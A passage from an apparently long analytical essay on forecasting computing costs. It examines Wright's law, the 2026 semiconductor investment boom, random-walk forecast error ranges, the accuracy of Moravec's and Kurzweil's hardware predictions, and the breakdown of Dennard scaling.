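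The last two adjustments also don't help someone who wants to extrapolate the trend. If companies need more researchers because the best ones have left or because management has become slower, they still have to pay the extra researchers. The first adjustment matters more because it would mean that spending on making chips denser grew more slowly than the industry's total research budget.

Another objection is that transistor density measures only part of what the research achieved. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay from the early 2020s, Kressel reports that industry sources expected density to double over the next ten years, rather than every two. But he argues that computing systems will keep improving, because engineers can stack layers of circuitry, put memory closer to processors and replace copper connections with optical ones. Improvements in AI chips since then partly support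 his argument, since much of the gain came from specialised circuits and from using numbers with fewer bits.

However, Kressel doesn't measure how much research these other improvements require, and he notes that no reliable general metric of progress in computing exists. His argument is a good reason not to equate slower growth in density with stagnation, but it doesn't show that a constant research budget would be enough to sustain progress.

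### The rising cost of a factory

Chip factories have also become more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetic data. If the number of components per chip doubles every two years, a factory built four years later costs twice as much but puts four times as many components on each chip. If it makes the same number of chips, the factory cost per component halves in four years, instead of the two it would take if factory prices stayed constant.

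Rock's law seems to overstate how quickly chip factories have become more expensive. The memory-chip factories that Intel decided against in the mid-1980s would have cost $400 million. Doubling that every four years, as the law predicts, gives about $200 billion by the early 2020s, but Kressel puts the price of an advanced factory at more than $10 billion. Going from $400 million to $10 billion in 36 years means doubling about every eight years. The comparison is crude because the $400 million may have covered more than one factory and the $10 billion is a minimum, but neither is likely to explain a 20-fold gap.

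Even the slower rate is a problem over nine orders of magnitude. Component counts that double every two years take 60 years to grow that much. By then, a $10 billion factory would cost about $1.8 trillion if its price doubled every eight years, and about $330 trillion if it doubled every four. With 2% annual inflation, $330 trillion would be worth about $100 trillion in today's money, a little less than the world's current yearly output. Component counts and factory costs therefore can't both follow their traditional laws for that long.

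More expensive factories don't have to stop progress, since companies can spread the cost over more chips in a larger market. But fewer companies can afford to compete, and further progress depends more on sales growth.

### Wright's law and the time trend

Wright's law connects costs directly to production. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. In symbols,

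cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how quickly costs respond. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things, though cumulative production may also stand in for research, investment and economies of scale.

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially from x₀ at a rate g, so that x = x₀ × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

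cost = B × x₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

The first two factors are constant, so cost falls exponentially over time at a rate of wg. As long as production grows exponentially, a graph of cost against time, with cost on a logarithmic scale, will be straight whether the cause is production or the passage of time, so the data don't distinguish the two laws.

Transistor prices are a good example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates from 38 years of data that the experience exponent w was 0.849 and that cumulative production grew by 58.2% a year. Multiplying these gives a predicted price fall of 49.4% a year, close to the measured 49.8%. All three annual rates are in natural logarithms. Each doubling of cumulative production took only 14 months and cut the price by about 44%.

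Annual output grew at almost the same rate as cumulative production, and price fell nearly as fast, so total spending on transistors grew by only about 9% a year. Most of the growth in output came from the falling price. Because people buy more transistors when they are cheaper, the direction of cause between production and price is unclear.

### What happens when output stops growing

The two laws give very different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If annual output stays constant from some date, cumulative production grows linearly, as x₀ × (1 + gt), so each doubling takes longer than the last. Wright's law then predicts that cost will be divided by (1 + gt)^w.

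Constant spending is less restrictive than constant output, because the same budget buys more transistors as they get cheaper. If spending is constant, prices follow costs and w is below 1, cost under Wright's law falls by a factor of (1 + (1 − w)gt)^(w/(1 − w)). The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the transistor estimates.

| Years after the change | Fall in cost if the time trend continues | Wright's law with constant spending | Wright's law with constant output |
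|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140-fold | 35-fold | 5-fold |
| 20 | 20,000-fold | 300-fold | 9-fold |
| 40 | 380 million-fold | 4,800-fold | 15-fold |

After 20 years, the time trend predicts a fall of more than four orders of magnitude, while Wright's law with constant output predicts a fall of less than one. The middle column is sensitive to w. For memory chips, Lafond and colleagues estimate a w of 0.68 and production growth of 63.4% a year. Those values give only a 31-fold fall over 20 years of constant spending.

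The table shows how much a long extrapolation can depend on an assumption about production that the forecaster may not have stated. It is not a forecast, because its estimates come from a period when transistors became cheaper much faster than most kinds of computation do today.

### Which law forecasts better

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasts, which are forecasts made from only the data available at a past date, and compared them with what happened. Wright's law was the most accurate, but a simple exponential trend in time was close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

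They also tested a law based on annual production alone, which did worse over short periods, and one that combined cumulative production with time. The combined law fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. When two causes have always grown together, a statistical fit can attribute almost any share of the effect to each, and the forecast goes wrong if they later stop growing together.

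Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 products, using six years of data for each forecast. Wright's law was again only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare. Their Wright's law forecasts also used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and the small advantage could easily disappear if production had to be predicted too.

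In both datasets, production usually grew roughly exponentially, so neither comparison is a good test of what happens when it doesn't. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few exceptions to distinguish between the laws. Their results support using either law while production keeps growing as before, but they are not evidence that the time trend would continue if production stopped growing.

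### Evidence from wartime production

The Second World War provides a better test, because military needs largely determined how much American factories made, and output later fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses cost data for more than 500 military products, indexes of contract prices, and 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles.

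Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why these data are useful. Ford began making it in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but working hours per vehicle kept falling. A law based on annual output would have predicted that costs would rise again, unlike one based on cumulative production or time, which were both still increasing.

Across the three datasets, the authors attribute about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend over time. A law based on only one of these therefore seems incomplete. The balance varied widely between products, and a few years of making ships and vehicles may be a poor guide to decades of making chips. The trend over time also includes knowledge from other industries, which someone had to fund.

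An even split is still a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who can't separate the causes. In the transistor example with constant spending, it gives a fall of about 2,400-fold over 20 years, or 3.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.3 from the time trend and 2.5 from Wright's law.

### The investment boom of 2026

Spending on chips is growing much faster than the long-run trend in computing required. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, put global chip sales at $796 billion in 2025. Its December forecast, reported in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026), was $1.8 trillion for 2026 and $2.6 trillion for 2027.

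These figures greatly exaggerate the growth in production. Memory chips account for about 79% of the increase in 2026, and WSTS attributes their rising revenue partly to higher prices. Sales of logic chips, which include AI processors, are expected to grow by 55%, from about $300 billion to $464 billion. Wright's law predicts that costs fall as more units are made, so revenue growth from higher prices doesn't contribute to that fall. Expensive memory also makes computation cost more for buyers in the short run.

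Investment in factories is a more direct measure of future output. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five. Its 2026 capital budget is a record $60–64 billion, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October results call. Analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027, though TSMC said it was too early to give a figure. One of the newly announced factories is due to start mass production in the first half of 2028, so this year's investment will affect output for several years.

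The boom could also pay for a lot of research. Chip sales more than triple between 2025 and 2027 in the WSTS figures. If research budgets grew in proportion, the increase would equal nearly 18 years of growth at the 7% rate that Bloom and colleagues found. Companies couldn't hire that many good engineers in two years, and a shortage would push up wages. But a lack of research money is unlikely to stop progress in the next few years.

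### How long the growth could last

WSTS forecasts that semiconductor sales will grow by 44% in 2027, but they can't keep growing that fast for long. Starting from $2.6 trillion in 2027, they would exceed a tenth of the world's current yearly economic output in 2032 and all of it in 2038. A tenth is a generous limit for a single industry, so growth close to this pace can probably last about five more years at most.

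It could end much sooner. 聯合新聞網's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, lists tighter regulation of data centres in the United States and trouble financing purchases of Nvidia's AI chips as risks. Chip makers have misjudged demand badly before, as in 1984.

Short-term sales forecasts have also been too low. *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that WSTS forecast sales of about $1.9 trillion for 2027. Within five months, WSTS had raised that forecast by more than a third, well above the $2 trillion that Huang's headline gave for 2030. If experts can be this wrong about next year's sales, a forecast that depends on spending several decades ahead needs a very wide range.

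When the boom ends, progress may continue, but costs may not keep falling at the boom's rate. Factories already under construction will still open, and companies with too much capacity may sell below cost for a while. A sharp drop in prices just after a boom is therefore weak evidence of faster technical progress. It may even come before a slowdown, if companies respond to their losses by cutting research and cancelling factories.

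AI chips could improve much more slowly if growth in their cumulative production slowed. Epoch AI found that their performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose that half of this growth, measured in logarithms, comes from growth in cumulative production and half from a trend that continues regardless of production. If cumulative production then grew half as fast, performance per dollar would improve by about 35% a year. If its growth slowed almost to zero, the rate would be about 22%. Over ten years, performance per dollar would improve 54-fold at 49% a year, 20-fold at 35% and 7-fold at 22%.

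The even split comes from wartime factories, so these numbers are only illustrative. But even the middle case requires cumulative production to keep growing exponentially, which becomes harder to sustain with each order of magnitude. For forecasts beyond the next decade, it is safer to predict spending and production first, then estimate how far costs will fall as a result.

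## How forecast errors grow with the horizon

A forecast of computing costs several decades ahead needs a range as well as a best guess. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how wide that range should be for a forecaster who knows only a technology's past costs, and checks the answer against thousands of hindcasts.

### A trend line and a random walk

The usual way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

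y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, and μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. e(t) is that year's departure from the line. A departure in one year has no effect on the next, so the cost always returns to the line.

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's cost differs from the previous year's by the drift and a random shock, n(t). The standard deviation of these shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. A shock stays in the cost permanently unless a later one cancels it.

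Suppose a cost normally falls by 39% a year (0.5 in natural logarithms), but one year it doesn't fall at all. Under the trend-line model, the best forecast for the following year is a fall of 63%, which would bring the cost back to the line. Under the random-walk model, the best forecast is the usual 39%, which would leave the technology a year behind its old schedule. The random-walk model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

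### Two sources of error

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes in y. This average is the total change in y over those m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values of y. An unusual value at either end therefore changes the slope of the whole forecast.

The forecast for τ years ahead is the current value of y plus τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong in two ways:

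1. New shocks arrive. There are τ of them, each with variance K², so together they add K²τ to the expected squared error.
2. The estimated drift is wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which adds K²τ²/m.

The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast of a few years, the new shocks matter most, and the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. Once the horizon exceeds the length of the record, the error in the estimated drift matters more, and the typical forecast error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. With ten past changes and a 40-year horizon, the new shocks contribute 40 to the bracket and the error in the drift contributes 160, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from not knowing the true drift.

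The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. Estimating it from five past changes doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated volatility, while estimating it from 37 adds 6%.

The formula assumes that shocks in successive years are independent, whereas good and bad years for real technologies tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

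y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock and θ is the share of it that carries over to the next year. With their preferred value of θ = 0.63, a shock that lowers the logarithm of cost by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year. Over long horizons, the carry-over multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²), or 1.9, and makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large. Some of the carry-over may come from using yearly averages, which smooth out monthly changes in cost.

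### The test on past costs

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, mainly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept 53 of them. They collected these histories mainly because the data had been published. More than half of the technologies are chemicals, and the others include transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and American milk.

For each technology, they took every possible past date as a starting point, estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year of the series. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility to make errors comparable across technologies as different as DNA sequencing and milk.

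The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Without autocorrelation, the formula gave squared errors about half as large as the real ones, but with θ = 0.63 it fitted well at nearly every horizon. The distribution of the errors was also close to the predicted one. Because θ was chosen to match the errors, the match in their overall size can't count as a successful prediction. The way the errors grew and the shape of their distribution are better evidence, since adjusting a single number could easily have failed to fit them.

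The value of θ is a little doubtful, though. When they estimated it separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, which the test rejected as too low. They point out that short series give poor estimates of θ. Another possible explanation is that drifts change over time, which the model doesn't allow, and that the high θ makes up for some of the resulting error.

Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. At shorter horizons, they found no significant bias in either direction.

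The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because many of them overlap and one bad year in a series spoils dozens. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the whole dataset and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. Long series also carry more weight because they supply more forecasts. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, American milk, with a 79-year record, supplies 1,270, while the four kinds of computer hardware together supply 1,013. Giving each technology equal weight didn't change the results much. But only nine of the 53 series are long enough to test a 20-year forecast.

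### The thirteen technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they dropped 13 whose average yearly fall in cost was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone had at least a 10% probability of producing a fall that large. The 13 include nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and Brazilian ethanol.

But this test used each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts then tried to predict, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. The hindcasts include solar modules and leave out nuclear power, for example, although nobody in 1960 could have known which of them to drop. The first commercial nuclear power station had opened in 1956, and solar cells had found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. Solar modules have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity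 has roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

This may do little harm to the error formula. A random walk can have zero drift, so a price without a trend may still fit the model well. The test also removed some technologies because their prices were erratic. The price of Brazilian ethanol fell by about 5% a year, compared with 2% for milk, but it varied so much that ethanol failed the test.

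The exclusion is a more serious problem for estimating how often trends end. A technology that improves for fifteen years and then gets more expensive for fifteen will probably fail the test, which removes its bad forecasts from the results. Trends that only slowed can still pass, and Farmer and Lafond note that the 53 series contain several clear breaks. Even so, the tendency for progress to be slower than forecast might well have been stronger with all 66 technologies. Farmer and Lafond also found similar errors when they reran the analysis on random halves of the 53, but that can't show how the missing 13 would have changed the results. A fairer test would include the technologies that were improving at each past date, judged using only the data available then.

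### A forecast of nine orders of magnitude

Farmer and Lafond estimate from 37 yearly changes that the natural logarithm of a transistor's price has a drift of −0.50 per year and a volatility of 0.24. In a typical year, the price fell by between 23% and 52%. At this drift, the price takes 41.4 years to fall by nine orders of magnitude, which is 20.7 in natural logarithms.

At that horizon, τ + τ²/m is 41.4 + 46.3 = 87.7. Multiplying its square root, about 9.4, by the volatility gives a standard deviation of 2.25 in natural log units, or just under one order of magnitude. Two standard deviations are about two orders of magnitude, and accounting for autocorrelation raises this to 2.7 orders of magnitude.

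| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price, in orders of magnitude | Two standard deviations, independent shocks | Two standard deviations, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | ±0.7 | ±1.0 |
| 20 | 4.3 | ±1.2 | ±1.6 |
| 41.4 | 9.0 | ±2.0 | ±2.7 |

If the model is right, about 95% of outcomes should fall within two standard deviations of the central forecast. In that range, the price would fall by 6.3 to 11.7 orders of magnitude over 41 years, so the central forecast of nine orders could be wrong by a factor of nearly 500 in either direction. A fall of nine orders might take about 31 to 57 years.

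Forecasts would be far more certain if the same yearly changes came from independent departures around a fixed trend line. Two standard deviations at 41 years would then be only about 0.2 orders of magnitude. Someone who draws a straight line through past prices and expects future prices to stay as close to it as past ones did implicitly assumes this.

The forecasts are also medians. Costs can be much further above the median in dollars than below it, so the average cost across the model's possible futures is about five times the median at 20 years and more than 100 times at 41 years. A budget based on the median would therefore fall well below the expected cost of a large calculation far in the future.

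Transistor prices were unusually steady. Across the 53 technologies, faster progress usually came with higher volatility, and the fitted relationship would give a technology with the drift of transistor prices a volatility of 0.40. Memory chips had a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. At that rate, a price drop of nine orders of magnitude would take 46 years, and the forecast band would be ±4.6 orders.

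A horizon of 41 years is also well beyond the main test's maximum of 20. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with horizons of up to 73 years and found similar results, but milk was the only product with forecasts longer than 34 years.

The model also can't represent a trend that ends. Under the model, the chance that transistor prices fall by less than three orders of magnitude in 41 years is about three in a million. Prices would fall that little if they dropped at the usual rate for 14 years and then stopped. The trend has depended so much on growing production and research that it is hard to believe the chance is anywhere near that small.

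Forecasters in 1985 and 2006 who extrapolated past rates of change in computing costs would have missed by 2.7 and about 2.3 orders of magnitude within two decades. The model's error ranges for them are ±1.6 and ±1.8 orders, given the volatility of transistor prices and the amount of data each forecaster had. The comparison is rough because transistor prices are not the same as computing costs, and the 2006 case joins two different data series. But two misses this large in opposite directions suggest that the drift changes for a decade or more at a time. The range for computing costs should therefore be wider than the one in the table.

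### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond published one forecast of their own, for the price of solar modules. A module cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Applying their formula gives these prices:

| Year | Median forecast per watt, 2013 dollars | Two-standard-deviation range |
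|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.27 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast range is wide partly because prices were far from the trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility.

Only a very large change in price would contradict this forecast. Module prices of 10 cents and 60 cents in 2025 would both fall inside the range, although the first is 0.4 orders of magnitude below the median and the second 0.4 above it. The price in any one year is therefore a much weaker test of the model than the pooled hindcasts. The forecast covers only the module, not installation or storage.

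### Scoring Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy by particular dates, to estimate when a cheap machine would match the processing power of a human brain. The scores below cover only their hardware forecasts, not their estimates of the brain's processing power.

Ponce's chart of 51 GPUs, drawn from Epoch AI's data, gives figures to compare the forecasts with. The most cost-effective GPU in 2008 performed about 500 million operations per second per dollar, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for $1,000. The most cost-effective GPU in 2022 performed just over 50 billion per dollar, or about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. According to Our World in Data, these are theoretical peaks for 32-bit arithmetic and exclude running costs. The prices are in 2024 dollars, and in late-1990s dollars the operations per dollar would be almost twice as high. Moravec also counted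 instructions rather than floating-point operations. Given these differences, a forecast error of less than half an order of magnitude means little.

| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Actual | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s, for 2020 or 2030 | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹³ in 2022 | 1.7 too low |
| Moravec's 1997 curve, extended to 2015 | 10¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.5 too high |
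| Moravec, 1997, for before 2030 | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ in 2022 | 0.3 short, with eight years left |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula, for 2008 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 too low |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula, for 2022 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2.0 too high |
| Kurzweil, 2001, for about 2023 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹³ in 2022 | 2.6 too high |

The earliest forecast in the table comes from *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), where Moravec recalls predicting in the 1980s that a $10,000 computer would perform ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. An often-quoted sentence from his 1988 book *Mind Children* gives the price as $1,000 by 2030. At that price, the forecast was too low by 0.7 orders of magnitude rather than 1.7.

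In the 1990s, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's power to 100 trillion operations per second. He also found that computing costs had begun to fall faster, so he now expected a $1,000 machine to reach the new target by about 2030. The date had hardly moved, but he expected 100 times as much computing per dollar by then as in his earlier forecast (or ten times as much as in the *Mind Children* version). About a decade of new data had shifted a long-range forecast by one or two orders of magnitude. In the random-walk formula, errors in the estimated drift shift long-range forecasts in the same way.

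*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the reasoning behind the later forecast. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s, and Moravec thought the pace might increase further. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a personal computer of 1997 managed just over 100 million instructions per second and cost a few thousand dollars. Reaching 100 trillion instructions per second takes about 20 doublings, plus one or two more to bring the price down to $1,000, so yearly doubling would have got there before 2020. Moravec allowed until 2030, and that margin is a large part of why the forecast looks good.

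Grace (2015) checked the curve partway through the forecast period. It implied that a billion floating-point operations per second would cost about $1 in 2015, and she estimated the actual price at $3. General-purpose processors were also behind the curve. One dataset that AI Impacts examined implies that $1,000 bought about 630 billion instructions per second in 2014, compared with the 2.3 trillion that Grace read off the curve for 2015. GPUs are the main reason the forecast for the 2020s is nearly on schedule.

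As with lithography, Moravec's forecast of the trend was more accurate than his forecast of the technology that would sustain it. He expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing conventional transistors within about a decade and perhaps to speed up progress, but the GPUs of 2022 still used conventional transistors.

### Why Kurzweil's curve overshot

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that the growth rate was increasing. He assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing they do. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes knowledge accumulate faster still and keeps shortening the doubling time.

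This requires each unit of computing to add as much useful knowledge as the last. That is hard to reconcile with the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for Moore's law.

Kurzweil fitted a formula of this kind to machines of the twentieth century:

operations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The formula gives 10^9.4 for 2000, 10^11.5 for 2008 and 10^15.7 for 2022. The 2008 figure was very close to the actual value for GPUs. Over the next 14 years, the formula predicted a gain of 4.2 orders of magnitude, but GPUs gained 2.0, so almost all of the error arose after 2008.

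Other ways of continuing the trend from the formula's value for 2000 give very different forecasts for 2022, when the actual figure was about 10^13.7.

| Growth after 2000 | Forecast for 2022 | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The formula's average rate for 1900–2000 | 10^12.6 | 1.1 too low |
| The drift of transistor prices, 0.50 a year | 10^14.2 | 0.5 too high |
| The formula's rate in 2000, held constant | 10^14.9 | 1.2 too high |
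| The formula's rising rate | 10^15.7 | 2.0 too high |

Assuming that growth would continue to accelerate thus accounts for about 0.8 of the two orders of magnitude, and assuming that the rate of 2000 would last accounts for the other 1.2. The transistor drift gives the most accurate forecast, but Farmer and Lafond only published it later. A forecaster in 2001 had no obvious way to choose between these rates, and the resulting forecasts differ by three orders of magnitude after just 22 years.

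Kurzweil's forecast still looks too high, by a rough estimate, when computing is measured in 8-bit rather than 32-bit arithmetic. The lower precision may be a fairer measure because his figures after 2000 assume the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. According to Epoch AI's data on AI chips, buyers got about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023. Dividing by eight for 8-bit numbers gives 7 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, which is about 2.5 orders of magnitude below his forecast of 2 × 10¹⁶. Kurzweil's own later data also fell about two orders short in 2023, according to the blog essay *Halfway to the Singularity*.

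*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more favourable view. It adds a recent AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's plot and concludes that the trend continued "essentially unabated" from 1900 to 2023. The disagreement is partly about scale. Kurzweil's formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude over that period, so a point two orders of magnitude too low still looks close to the curve, even though a buyer would get only a hundredth of the computing that the curve predicted.

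Some of his other forecasts are even steeper. A list in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* has $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ operations per second as early as 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* cites figures from his 2005 book of about 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That is nine orders of magnitude in roughly 13 years, or a fivefold improvement every year. At the drift of transistor prices, the same improvement would take 41 years.

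The figure for the early 2030s will be the first of these that can be checked. Rising from 5 × 10¹³ in 2022 to 10¹⁷ in 2032 requires growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude. Growth of 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, would produce 1.7 over the same period.

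## Where computing trends have slowed, and the physical room left

Farmer and Lafond's error ranges allow for long runs of good or bad luck, but not for a trend that ends. One of the best-known trends in computing ended around 2005, when processor clock speeds (the number of steps a chip takes each second) nearly stopped rising, while transistor counts kept growing.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

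Until then, engineers had made transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter by following Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor uses energy of roughly C × V² each time it switches, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Suppose engineers reduce the voltage and every dimension of the transistor by a factor of 1.4.

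1. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area.
2. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor of 2, so each switch uses 2.8 times less energy.
3. Each transistor can switch 1.4 times as often.
4. The power of one transistor, which is energy per switch times switches per second, therefore halves.

The chip then has twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and gives off the same heat.

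The rule failed because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, this leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. The 60 millivolts depends on temperature, not size, so smaller transistors don't help. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes transistors slow. By the mid-2000s the insulating layer inside each transistor was also only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through that too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micron features to about 10% at 100 nanometres.

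If the voltage stays fixed, a shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. Twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast would then produce twice the heat from the same area, and 32 times as much after five shrinks. To avoid this, manufacturers kept clock speeds nearly constant. *Dennard scaling*, a blog post by jpluimers (2025), quotes Wikipedia's figures of 4 gigahertz and about 100 watts per processor since 2005. A course text, also called *Dennard scaling*, dates the first problems to a 2004 Pentium 4 and the full breakdown to around 2006.

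Those are round numbers for general-purpose processors. Nvidia's H100, a GPU for AI, runs at only 1.83 gigahertz but draws 700 watts.

Between 2005 and 2025, ten more shrinks under Dennard's rule, one every two years, would have raised clock speeds 32-fold, to about 130 gigahertz. A 2005 forecast based on the rule would have been too high by about one and a half orders of magnitude.

### What kept improving

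Transistor counts on the largest chips have doubled about every 2.4 years since 2004, but designers have found it harder to turn the extra transistors into speed. They put several processors on each chip, which helps only if programmers can divide the work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can't make it more than ten times as fast. CPU price-performance began improving more slowly around 2004, while GPUs, which do work that divides easily, improved faster.

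In 2017 An Steegen of imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the large chip makers, said that manufacturers could still double the number of transistors, but that shrinking them brought diminishing returns. She called the earlier period the "happy scaling era".

Energy efficiency also kept improving, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. The rate of improvement therefore fell from 2.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude per decade.

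Extrapolating the growth in leakage would also have misled forecasters. Industry projections of the early 2000s had leakage becoming the largest use of power by the end of that decade. Manufacturers then introduced transistors with fins, which leak far less. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would leak 520 watts if they were of an older type and about 0.01 watts if they had a good fin design. But fins did not restore Dennard scaling, because the 60-millivolt rule still applies to them. Processors today run at about 0.7 volts. Under Dennard's rule, a hundredfold increase in density would require lowering that to about 0.07 volts, and Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips can work below about 0.1 volts.

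### Density in late 2026

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its manufacturing processes are a good guide to the state of the art. Process names such as N2 ("2 nanometres") and A14 ("14 ångströms", or 1.4 nanometres) are marketing labels that no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.

| Process | Production | Density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | End of 2022 | 1.6–1.7 times N5 | – |
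| N2 | Late 2025 | At least 1.15 times N3 | 30% below N3 |
| N2U | 2028 (planned) | 1.02–1.03 times N2P | 8–10% below N2P |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | 1.25 times N2P | 23% below N2P |
| A13 | 2029 (planned) | 1.06 times A14 | – |

N2P is an improved version of N2. The N3 density comes from Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*, and the N2 figures come from a TSMC paper quoted in LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. TSMC (2026) announced the gains for N2U, and Schilling's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (2026) reports those for A14. 大原's *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！* (2026) reports that A16, a process between N2 and A14, supplies power from the back of the chip but raises density by only 7–10%.

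If A14 arrives on time, density will have risen about 1.4-fold in the five and a half years since N3. At that pace it doubles every ten or eleven years, much as Kressel's industry sources expected. Measured from N5 in 2020, it doubles about every six years, because that period includes the larger step from N5 to N3. These estimates are rough because some of the underlying density figures cover only logic circuits and others cover a whole chip. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* puts N2 at about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, but warns that such numbers depend heavily on the assumed mix of circuits.

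A14 is less speculative than the processes after it. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that in November 2026 TSMC released the tools customers need to start designing chips for A14.

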